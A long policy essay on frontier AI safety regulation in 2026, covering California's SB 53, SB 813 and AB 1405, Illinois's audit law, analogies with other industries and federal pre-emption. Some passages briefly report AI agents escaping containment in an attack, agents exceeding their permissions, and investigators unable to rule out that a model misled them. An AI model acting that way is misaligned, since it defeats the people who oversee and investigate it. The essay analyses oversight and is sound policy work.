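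The proposed solution is for developers to publish how they handle severe risks, summarise their tests and report incidents, so that legislators can use this material to write better rules later. Singer and Phillips-Robins call SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Developers had left much undisclosed. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 transparency index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for what they disclosed about mitigating risks.

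Defenders also point to expertise. A developer's staff have run the tests, seen which attacks succeed, and know how much each filter slows the system and how often it wrongly refuses questions. Officials would have to learn all this from the companies anyway. The California group therefore recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which the state relies on companies' knowledge and has independent people check their claims.

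The third argument is that fixed rules become outdated quickly. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Bailey (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The EU's delay in producing standards for high-risk systems supports this argument. But the argument is stronger against rules about methods than against rules about results. A requirement to use a particular kind of filter may be obsolete within a year, while a requirement that expert attackers almost never get a usable answer would still make sense.

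Prescriptive rules can also work well once people know what to prescribe. The California group's own examples of successful regulation include building codes, which it describes as "extremely prescriptive". California limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and this hasn't stopped builders from building houses. But building codes came out of long trial and error, which is hard to repeat when the errors could be catastrophic.

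These defenders all want more than disclosure. *Trust but Verify* states that California should go further than SB 53, and that it needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

### Input and authorship

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts the point about expertise but draws a different conclusion. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) argues that developers should have real input into safety standards, but that "input is different from authorship". Similarly, a pharmaceutical company knows its drug better than any official does and supplies most of the evidence about it, but is not allowed to decide alone that the drug is safe enough to sell.

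ARI separates compliance (whether a developer follows its framework) from adequacy (whether the framework is good enough). For the developer that promised to have two outside teams attack its biological filter for 200 hours each, an auditor can check compliance from the teams' records. Whether 200 hours is enough is a question of adequacy, and the answer depends partly on how much risk the public should bear. ARI would let private auditors help check compliance but would never let the government delegate the judgement of adequacy. California's Attorney General can enforce compliance under SB 53, but nobody has the power to rule on adequacy.

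ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. The exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI made for competition support this claim, but Google DeepMind tightened its security in April 2026, so the full record is more mixed. ARI also goes too far in claiming that no law requires developers to address their risks adequately, unless it means American law. The EU requires developers to mitigate risks, and although this duty is vague, developers cannot rewrite it as they can their own frameworks.

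A common objection to self-regulation is that AI companies judge their own work. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, gives a psychological version of this objection. He recalls that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. He assumed that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. People can misjudge risks this way without lying, and safety staff at AI companies are under more pressure than he was, because finding a filter inadequate can delay a product worth billions.

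Bengio has also criticised the lack of independent oversight of advanced AI, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs at the world's top AI companies* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 AI experts signed a public letter in September calling for more independent oversight. But Bengio also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, which tells companies to draft their own frameworks, so he presumably objects less to companies writing safeguards than to having no one independent judge them.

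Defenders can answer that their slogan includes "verify". Bommasani and colleagues devote much of their report to industries that misled the public about what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that claims need independent verification, though they do not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

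ARI quotes this passage against SB 53. It points out that the Act provides no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism is fair, and it comes almost entirely from the experts whose advice the Act followed.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Writing down a safeguard does not create it, whether a company or a government does the writing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It finds that the proposal's obligations form a sequence, although they look like a list, and that OpenAI left the prerequisites unstated. For example, companies cannot publish comparable test results until somebody has agreed on the tests.

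Companies may also fail to use safeguards they already have. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on models they run internally. Enforcement can help if a company has promised monitoring in its framework but switched it off, because a regulator with access can find out and order the company to switch it on again.

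Nobody has invented a filter that passes the 200-hour test, and engineers would be no closer to one if California's legislature had written the test into law itself. This objection therefore gives no reason to prefer government standards to company frameworks, and it counts against critics who expect a regulator to supply the missing content.

The best reply is that a strict rule can make companies invent safeguards they don't yet have. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut some exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years, though they had no proven way to do it. They had a strong reason to find one because they could not sell cars that failed the test. They won extensions, but most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Usually, though, the safeguard exists before the rule. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the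 United States required belts in new cars from 1968.

The carmakers could also measure their progress with a probe in the exhaust pipe. AI developers cannot measure as reliably how much a filter reduces the risk of a biological attack, so they could invent something that passes the test and still fails in use. Even so, the pressure on carmakers came from the ban on selling a car that failed. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, calls this a "forcing function" and argues that disclosure lacks one. A company could write such a ban into its own framework, and some have promised something close to it, but a company cannot remove a ban imposed by a legislature.

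### Rules that make companies plan

Other industries have worked for decades under laws that tell companies to write their own safety plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares such laws with two more familiar kinds of rule. The examples in this table apply the paper's categories to the biological filter.

| Kind of rule | What the regulator fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
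| Technology-based | The method | Every developer must screen answers with a second program |
| Performance-based | The result | Expert attackers may get a usable answer in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts |
| Management-based | The planning | Every developer must analyse how attackers could get past its filter, choose countermeasures and carry them out |

SB 53 relies mostly on management-based regulation, which makes companies plan. It is a weak example because it asks developers to describe their approach to planning. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation leaves decisions to the people with the most information, so the measures may be cheaper and work better. They add that managers are more likely to follow rules they regard as reasonable, and that companies can experiment.

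They find that planning rules can be effective when companies differ from one another and the regulator has difficulty monitoring results. If companies were all alike, the regulator could instead find the best method and prescribe it to everyone, and if results were easy to measure, it could set a target and let companies decide how to meet it.

Frontier AI clearly meets the monitoring condition, because nobody can count the biological attacks that a filter prevented. It only partly meets the other condition. When SB 53 passed, its main duties fell on about five companies, which build broadly similar products. Their release methods differ, and a company that publishes its weights cannot rely on a filter running on its own servers. But a regulator could write separate rules for the two cases, which it could hardly do for thousands of food plants. The better argument for planning rules in AI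 is that nobody yet knows which method to prescribe.

The US rules for meat processing are an example of a stronger version. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring processors to identify hazards at every stage of production, find the points where they can control those hazards, and set a limit for each point. A plant that cooks ham might choose the oven, set a minimum temperature, record the temperature of every batch, and hold back any batch that falls short. It must also plan how to correct failures and prevent them from recurring. The plant chooses its own limits and methods, and inspectors do not approve the plan in advance.

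Inspectors can, however, read the plan and all its records, and take their own samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan does not meet the government's requirements, or if it ships contaminated meat, which a laboratory can test for. The law therefore imposes a duty about the result as well as the plan. California's law adds no such duty to the developer's framework. The EU does require companies to mitigate risks, but there is no laboratory test for whether they have done so.

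Chemical plants are a closer comparison to AI because their worst accidents are rare and severe. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. A 1992 federal rule requires companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to reduce the risk, and make sure that staff follow them. Such a rule is hard to evaluate because accidents are rare, so a plant that has gone ten years without an explosion may be well run or lucky.

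Coglianese and Lazer conclude that planning rules entangle regulators and companies far more than other kinds of rules do, partly because it is unclear what counts as good management. An agency that cannot write a technical standard may also struggle to recognise a bad plan.

### Did planning reduce pollution?

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied planning laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. The laws required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk, but let them choose the measures. Bennear tracked just over 31,000 plants across the country and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

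All of these plants reported their releases to a public federal register, so the comparison gives some idea of what compulsory planning adds to compulsory disclosure. The result is encouraging for laws that require frameworks as well as reports. Disclosure may have helped too. Reported releases nationwide fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, soon after the register began, although other environmental rules became stricter in the same period.

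The main weakness of the evidence is that plants estimated their own releases, and inspectors checked few of the estimates. A plant could look cleaner just by changing how it calculated its releases. Bennear examined one version of this problem, whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, but comparing reported figures cannot rule out biased estimates altogether.

The result applies only partly to AI. Chemical releases are continuous and measurable, so a manager can see whether last year's plan worked. A plan may also save money, since a plant that wastes less solvent buys less of it. By contrast, a filter against biological misuse costs money and annoys legitimate users, and the developer learns very little from a year without an attack. Planning might therefore do more to prevent frequent AI failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions, than to prevent the catastrophes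 that SB 53 defines.

In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think planning deserves more attention because it can produce good results. But even for pollution, they think those results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make planning the main approach to environmental protection.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a strong example for critics of self-regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes aircraft safety standards and must certify every new type, but it may authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and made it more powerful, but the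 FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this.

The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA delegated less than the American AI laws do. It wrote the standards itself, and no airline could fly the aircraft without its certificate. It still missed a decisive change, despite those powers and decades of experience. California's officials are in a weaker position to notice one, because they receive summaries and approve nothing. An AI developer can also change a model or its safeguards after testing, and outsiders depend on the company to tell them which changes matter.

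But the case does not show that delegation always fails. American regulators had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and after the crashes Congress tightened the system but kept it. Boeing could also have deceived government engineers if they had done all the checking, since they would still have needed its information. The greater worry is that an AI failure may be harder to stop. Aviation authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash, but nobody can withdraw an AI model from use once its weights are on the internet.

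### Will stricter rules follow in time?

If disclosure soon leads to good rules, delegation is a sensible first stage. If it doesn't, the first stage becomes the whole policy.

The tobacco case gives defenders of disclosure reason to worry. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying smoking "may be hazardous". According to Bommasani and colleagues, weak federal rules also overrode stronger state efforts. The companies reached their major settlement with the states only in 1998. The California group itself warns that, with AI, society has only a fraction of the time it took to settle the argument over seat belts.

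AI legislation has moved faster than that. SB 53 inspired laws in New York and Illinois within about a year, and Illinois added a compulsory audit. California is considering a wider definition of reportable incidents, and OpenAI has asked for a stronger Act. It is less clear that the Act's disclosures caused this. The attack on Hugging Face did much to change the debate in 2026, and California's emergency office had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. Accidents may influence legislators more than documents do, in which case the evidence comes at the same time as the harm it was supposed to prevent.

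ARI worries mainly about Congress, which can take years to change a law even when most people agree it needs changing. A national version of SB 53 without a power to update it could become a weak federal rule like the one in the tobacco case, especially if it also overrode state laws.

When no standards have been agreed, governments may also intervene without clear criteria. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes this as a de facto licensing scheme and objects that the criteria were unspecified. Companies that resist written standards because they want to release their models freely may end up less free to do so.

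### Does competition weaken the frameworks?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53 makes competition fairer because it legally requires practices that major companies already claim to follow. A careful company then has less reason to fear that a rival will gain an advantage by publishing a safety framework and ignoring it.

A law that holds developers to their own promises can penalize broken promises, but it doesn't prevent weak ones. A company that promises to have experts attack its model for 200 hours before release may launch weeks after a rival that promises 20 hours, and it can catch up by promising less. To remove this incentive, a law would have to set a minimum for both companies, and that minimum would not bind a rival outside the law's jurisdiction.

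The California group noted that competitive pressure may discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks, and recommended incentives for them to create and follow good ones. Brookings expects some pressure for safety to come from investors and large customers as they begin to ask for risk assessments. That could work for failures that hurt customers, such as a coding agent that leaks their data. But a bank that buys an AI model has little commercial reason to ask how well the model's safeguards would stop someone from using it to plan a biological attack.

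### Can outsiders judge what is good enough?

The arguments on both sides depend on outsiders being able to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. If they cannot, legislators will learn little from published frameworks, and regulators will be guessing when they set minimum standards.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* proposes that companies publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, without needing a regulator's approval. Scientists and the public could then evaluate them and suggest improvements. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show that outside experts can find gaps in such an argument. But METR saw material that the public did not, and redacting a safety case's most important evidence would make public criticism much less useful.

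ARI is more confident that the government can maintain the deep expertise it needs. It thinks the likely bottleneck is the number of examinations, not the competence of the examiners. It concedes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists today. The California group was more cautious about the science, and in 2025 described methods for evaluating models as nascent and ad hoc.

The pool of experts is also small, and the companies recruit from it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group and co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, had moved to Anthropic by the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report. One of the report's advisers had gone to OpenAI, and the state had recruited another author to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't discredit their work, but they show how hard it may be for a regulator to hire people who understand frontier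 models and have no ties to the companies that build them.

Outsiders can show that a safeguard is bad more easily than they can show it is good. A team that gets a usable answer past a biological filter in an afternoon has proved that the filter is weak, but 200 hours of failed attempts show only that the team could not break it in that time. A regulator could therefore start rejecting clearly inadequate filters long before anyone knew how to certify an adequate one.

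## Which minimum standards and outside checks have been enacted or proposed?

California may soon have a regulator that can reject a clearly inadequate safeguard. On 18 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and several similar incidents, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on at least four possible changes to the law:

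- Large developers would host independent verifiers in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Verifiers would check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and verifiers would keep testing whether it works.
- Developers would have to report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

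The kill switch came from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Under the second option, verifiers would have checked developers' documents against "standards determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", in the words of the California Governor's Office. A private verifier, possibly paid by the developer, would have decided which standards were adequate. The advice received in November gave that decision to the state.

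### What the November report recommends

The Government Operations Agency released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The report's main recommendation, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that "the state, not companies themselves," should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent verifiers would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

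California would still have to write the baseline standards. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists establishing them among the recommendations, with national and international standards as reference points. Details such as how many hours of attack a biological filter must withstand would be left to those standards. The report therefore also delegates, but to a public authority instead of the developer, and companies would have to follow the authority's standards even if they disagreed with them.

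Two of the recommendations name a safeguard. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down and have containment protocols that someone else has verified. A shutdown mechanism is much easier to specify than a filter, because an inspector can order a drill and watch whether the model stops. It suits cases like the July attack, where agents are running on the developer's own computers. It would do little against biological misuse, since an attacker who already has a usable answer no longer needs the model. It also can't shut down copies run from stolen or downloaded weights.

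The cap on self-improvement would work somewhat like a default rule, because the state could hold back a dangerous kind of development without first proving which safeguard was missing. No American state has been able to do that since New York dropped its deployment ban. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote that he had not expected to find a ban on recursive self-improvement on page six. But the recommendation would only give officials the power to impose limits, and they might never use it.

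They would also need something to measure. The report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could count this, but it is a rough proxy because a better research agent may achieve more with less computing power. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic found it hard to tell how much AI was speeding up its research.

Some of the other recommendations would give the state better evidence. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, says in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that a company that invests heavily in AI research would count as a large developer even if it had little revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, which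 lets a well-funded start-up train a frontier model without writing a framework.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers when he takes office in January. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so unless the legislature acts faster than usual, the new powers would start in 2028 and the standards would follow later. AVERI urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

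### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

Newsom signed two laws on outside checks nine days before the executive order. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the Government Operations Agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for recognising them. Newsom's order brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027.

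The criteria apply to the verifier rather than the model, and the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. One verifier might plan to spend 200 hours attacking a biological filter and another 20, and the agency could recognise both if it found them competent and independent. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, and these groups might eventually agree on a common test.

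Participation is voluntary, since Section 8898.4 states that SB 813 does not require anyone to engage a verifier to develop or operate a model. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not in itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Earlier versions of the bill offered certified developers more legal protection. According to the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification by a recognised private body would at first have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law has neither. Dropping these protections was sensible while no common standard existed, because a developer could have gained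 them by choosing the most lenient certifier. But companies now have little reason to hire a verifier beyond their reputation and a modest advantage in court.

The bill Newsom signed also left out a proposed state commission. In an earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum and advanced safety standards. Ten weeks after the signing, the report Newsom had commissioned recommended that the state set standards.

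The second law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more generally. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits that the law covers. Newsom's order brought the register's deadline forward to 1 December 2027 but did not change when the ban starts. Like SB 813, AB 1405 does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

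Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign to an audit anyone who had an important role in the audited activity at the client within the past 12 months. An early version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

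The auditor's report, which goes to the client, must describe any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose what the auditor could not examine. The last requirement is useful because the limits of a review can matter as much as its findings, as they did when METR and Redwood agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". There may be none for filtering biological answers, in which case auditors use their own methods. The two laws define a covered audit as one that examines a company's internal controls, processes or systems for complying with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 defined it as an audit of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Under the final definition, an auditor could confirm that a company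 has a sound procedure for testing its filter without finding out whether the filter works.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that no earlier US law had required such an audit. New York had removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, and California had removed one from SB 53 that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

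In other respects the Illinois Act resembles its predecessors. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

The auditor still verifies compliance with the developer's own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. If the two outside teams attacked the biological filter for 150 hours each instead of the promised 200, an auditor with the test records would discover the shortfall. In California, the state would probably need a whistleblower or a subpoena to find out. But if the framework allowed the filter to let through usable answers to 40 of 50 test questions, the auditor would have to report that a developer with a nearly useless filter had complied. The public might then trust that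 filter more than it would have without an audit.

Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet objected to the audit because Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. How subjective an audit is depends largely on how precisely the developer writes its framework. Counting hours or dangerous answers takes little judgement, but deciding whether a company applied "appropriate mitigations" takes a lot. Companies that dislike subjective audits can write precise frameworks. But they may instead write vague ones, because an audit makes it more likely that someone will notice a broken numerical promise. It won't be clear which effect is stronger until the first audits.

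An annual audit can also come too late to prevent harm. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers could have fallen entirely between two audits. A competent auditor should still find such a gap in the records, but only after the model had spent those months without part of its protection.

The table compares these measures by the three parts of the readiness problem.

| Measure | Does it write the safeguard down? | Does it help create one that works? | Does it let someone judge it? |
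|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 813** (criteria for verifiers due May 2027) | No | Slightly; working groups may agree on better tests | Only if the developer hires a verifier |
| **AB 1405** (register due December 2027) | No | Slightly; auditors suggest ways to fix deficiencies | It sets rules for auditors but requires no audit |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | No; the developer's framework does | Indirectly; a developer is more likely to build what an auditor will look for | An auditor judges compliance with the framework, not whether the framework is good enough |
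| **California's November recommendations** (not yet law) | Shutdown and containment only; future standards would cover the rest | Possibly, if a developer may not use a model that fails the standards | Yes, once the state has written standards |

The middle column is the weakest. The nearest thing to direct help is the report's proposal to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. This would give safety researchers more computing power but would make every audit more expensive.

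### Can anyone do the checking?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is 0.08% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Staff would cost extra, and a company might need several investigations a year, but the largest developers can clearly afford outside checks. Running the scheme would also cost the state a modest $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an estimate relayed in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyzed a 2025 version of the bill. Cost is a stronger objection to the November report's baseline standards, because they would apply to all AI developers, including small ones that SB 53 does not cover.

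The shortage of evaluators is harder to solve with money. The investigators had to understand the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They planned for two days but took six, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation". A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

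According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise that the Illinois audits will need. That may be enough for checking whether companies keep their promises, since accounting and security firms already do similar work. But testing whether a biological filter stops a skilled attacker takes virologists and specialists in attacking AI models, and large developers want to hire the same people. AB 1405's rule on former employees shrinks the pool of auditors a little further, though an auditor who helped build the filter a year earlier is unlikely to judge it well.

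Even a qualified evaluator may not be independent. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free, so it supplied both the tool and the funding for an inquiry into its own agents. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them. SB 813 lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result, but a verifier could still lose money if a company doesn't hire it again after a bad verdict.

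The November report therefore recommends that California license verifiers and consider having state officials assign them to companies. Assignment would relieve much of this pressure, because a company could no longer reward a lenient verifier with more work. Bullock observed that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays verifiers and who selects them, so this part could easily change.

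The EU already has outside experts whom the companies did not choose. Its scientific panel, established on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, can alert the Commission to a model that presents a concrete risk at EU level, which can lead to an investigation. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. But the panel can't replace the outside evaluations in the EU's Code, because someone still has to spend weeks testing each model.

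### Would standards come too early?

Defenders of SB 53 warn that early rules can entrench the wrong safeguards. The EU's experience with high-risk systems also suggests that if a committee is asked to write standards before practitioners agree on them, it may produce nothing for years.

Both objections are strong for biological misuse and much weaker for containment, which failed in the July attack. Security engineers already know how to restrict a test environment's network access, limit the credentials inside it and raise an alarm when something connects to an outside system. An authority could soon write minimum rules on these points, much as the EU's Code does for model weights. It could start by rejecting clearly inadequate biological filters and tighten the rule as testing improves.

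AVERI supports combining state standards with independent verification, and wants verifiers to begin by monitoring steps towards recursive self-improvement. This capability could make other standards obsolete most quickly, but the safeguards for it are among the least developed. At first, verifiers could report how fast a company is automating its research, but could not judge whether its protections are sufficient.

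### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress could override much of this state activity through pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal AI law could set minimum standards and let states exceed them, or it could prohibit states from setting stricter ones.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would codify the state laws and pre-empt the states. The law would specify very few new safeguards, because it would extend the reliance on developers' frameworks to the whole country. If Congress also included the Illinois audit, a national body of auditors could develop, but they would still check companies against the companies' own promises. Pre-emption could also stop California from adopting the baseline standards that its report recommends. Representatives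 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a separate draft bill. Whether any such bill grants the power to write and update standards matters more than how many state duties it copies.

The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. Lawyers disagree about how far this applies to frontier AI. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws of California, New York and Illinois similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The second view is more convincing at present, because a developer can use largely the same framework in all three states and give it to an auditor in Illinois. It would be less convincing if California set strict standards of its own and other states set different ones. A critic of the Illinois audit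 has already complained to CNHI that it breaks with the idea of three states following one framework.

Newsom presented the November recommendations in Washington and asked Congress and President Trump to adopt them or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting the state AI safety laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 cannot repeal those laws, so the administration would have to persuade a court to strike them down or Congress to override them.
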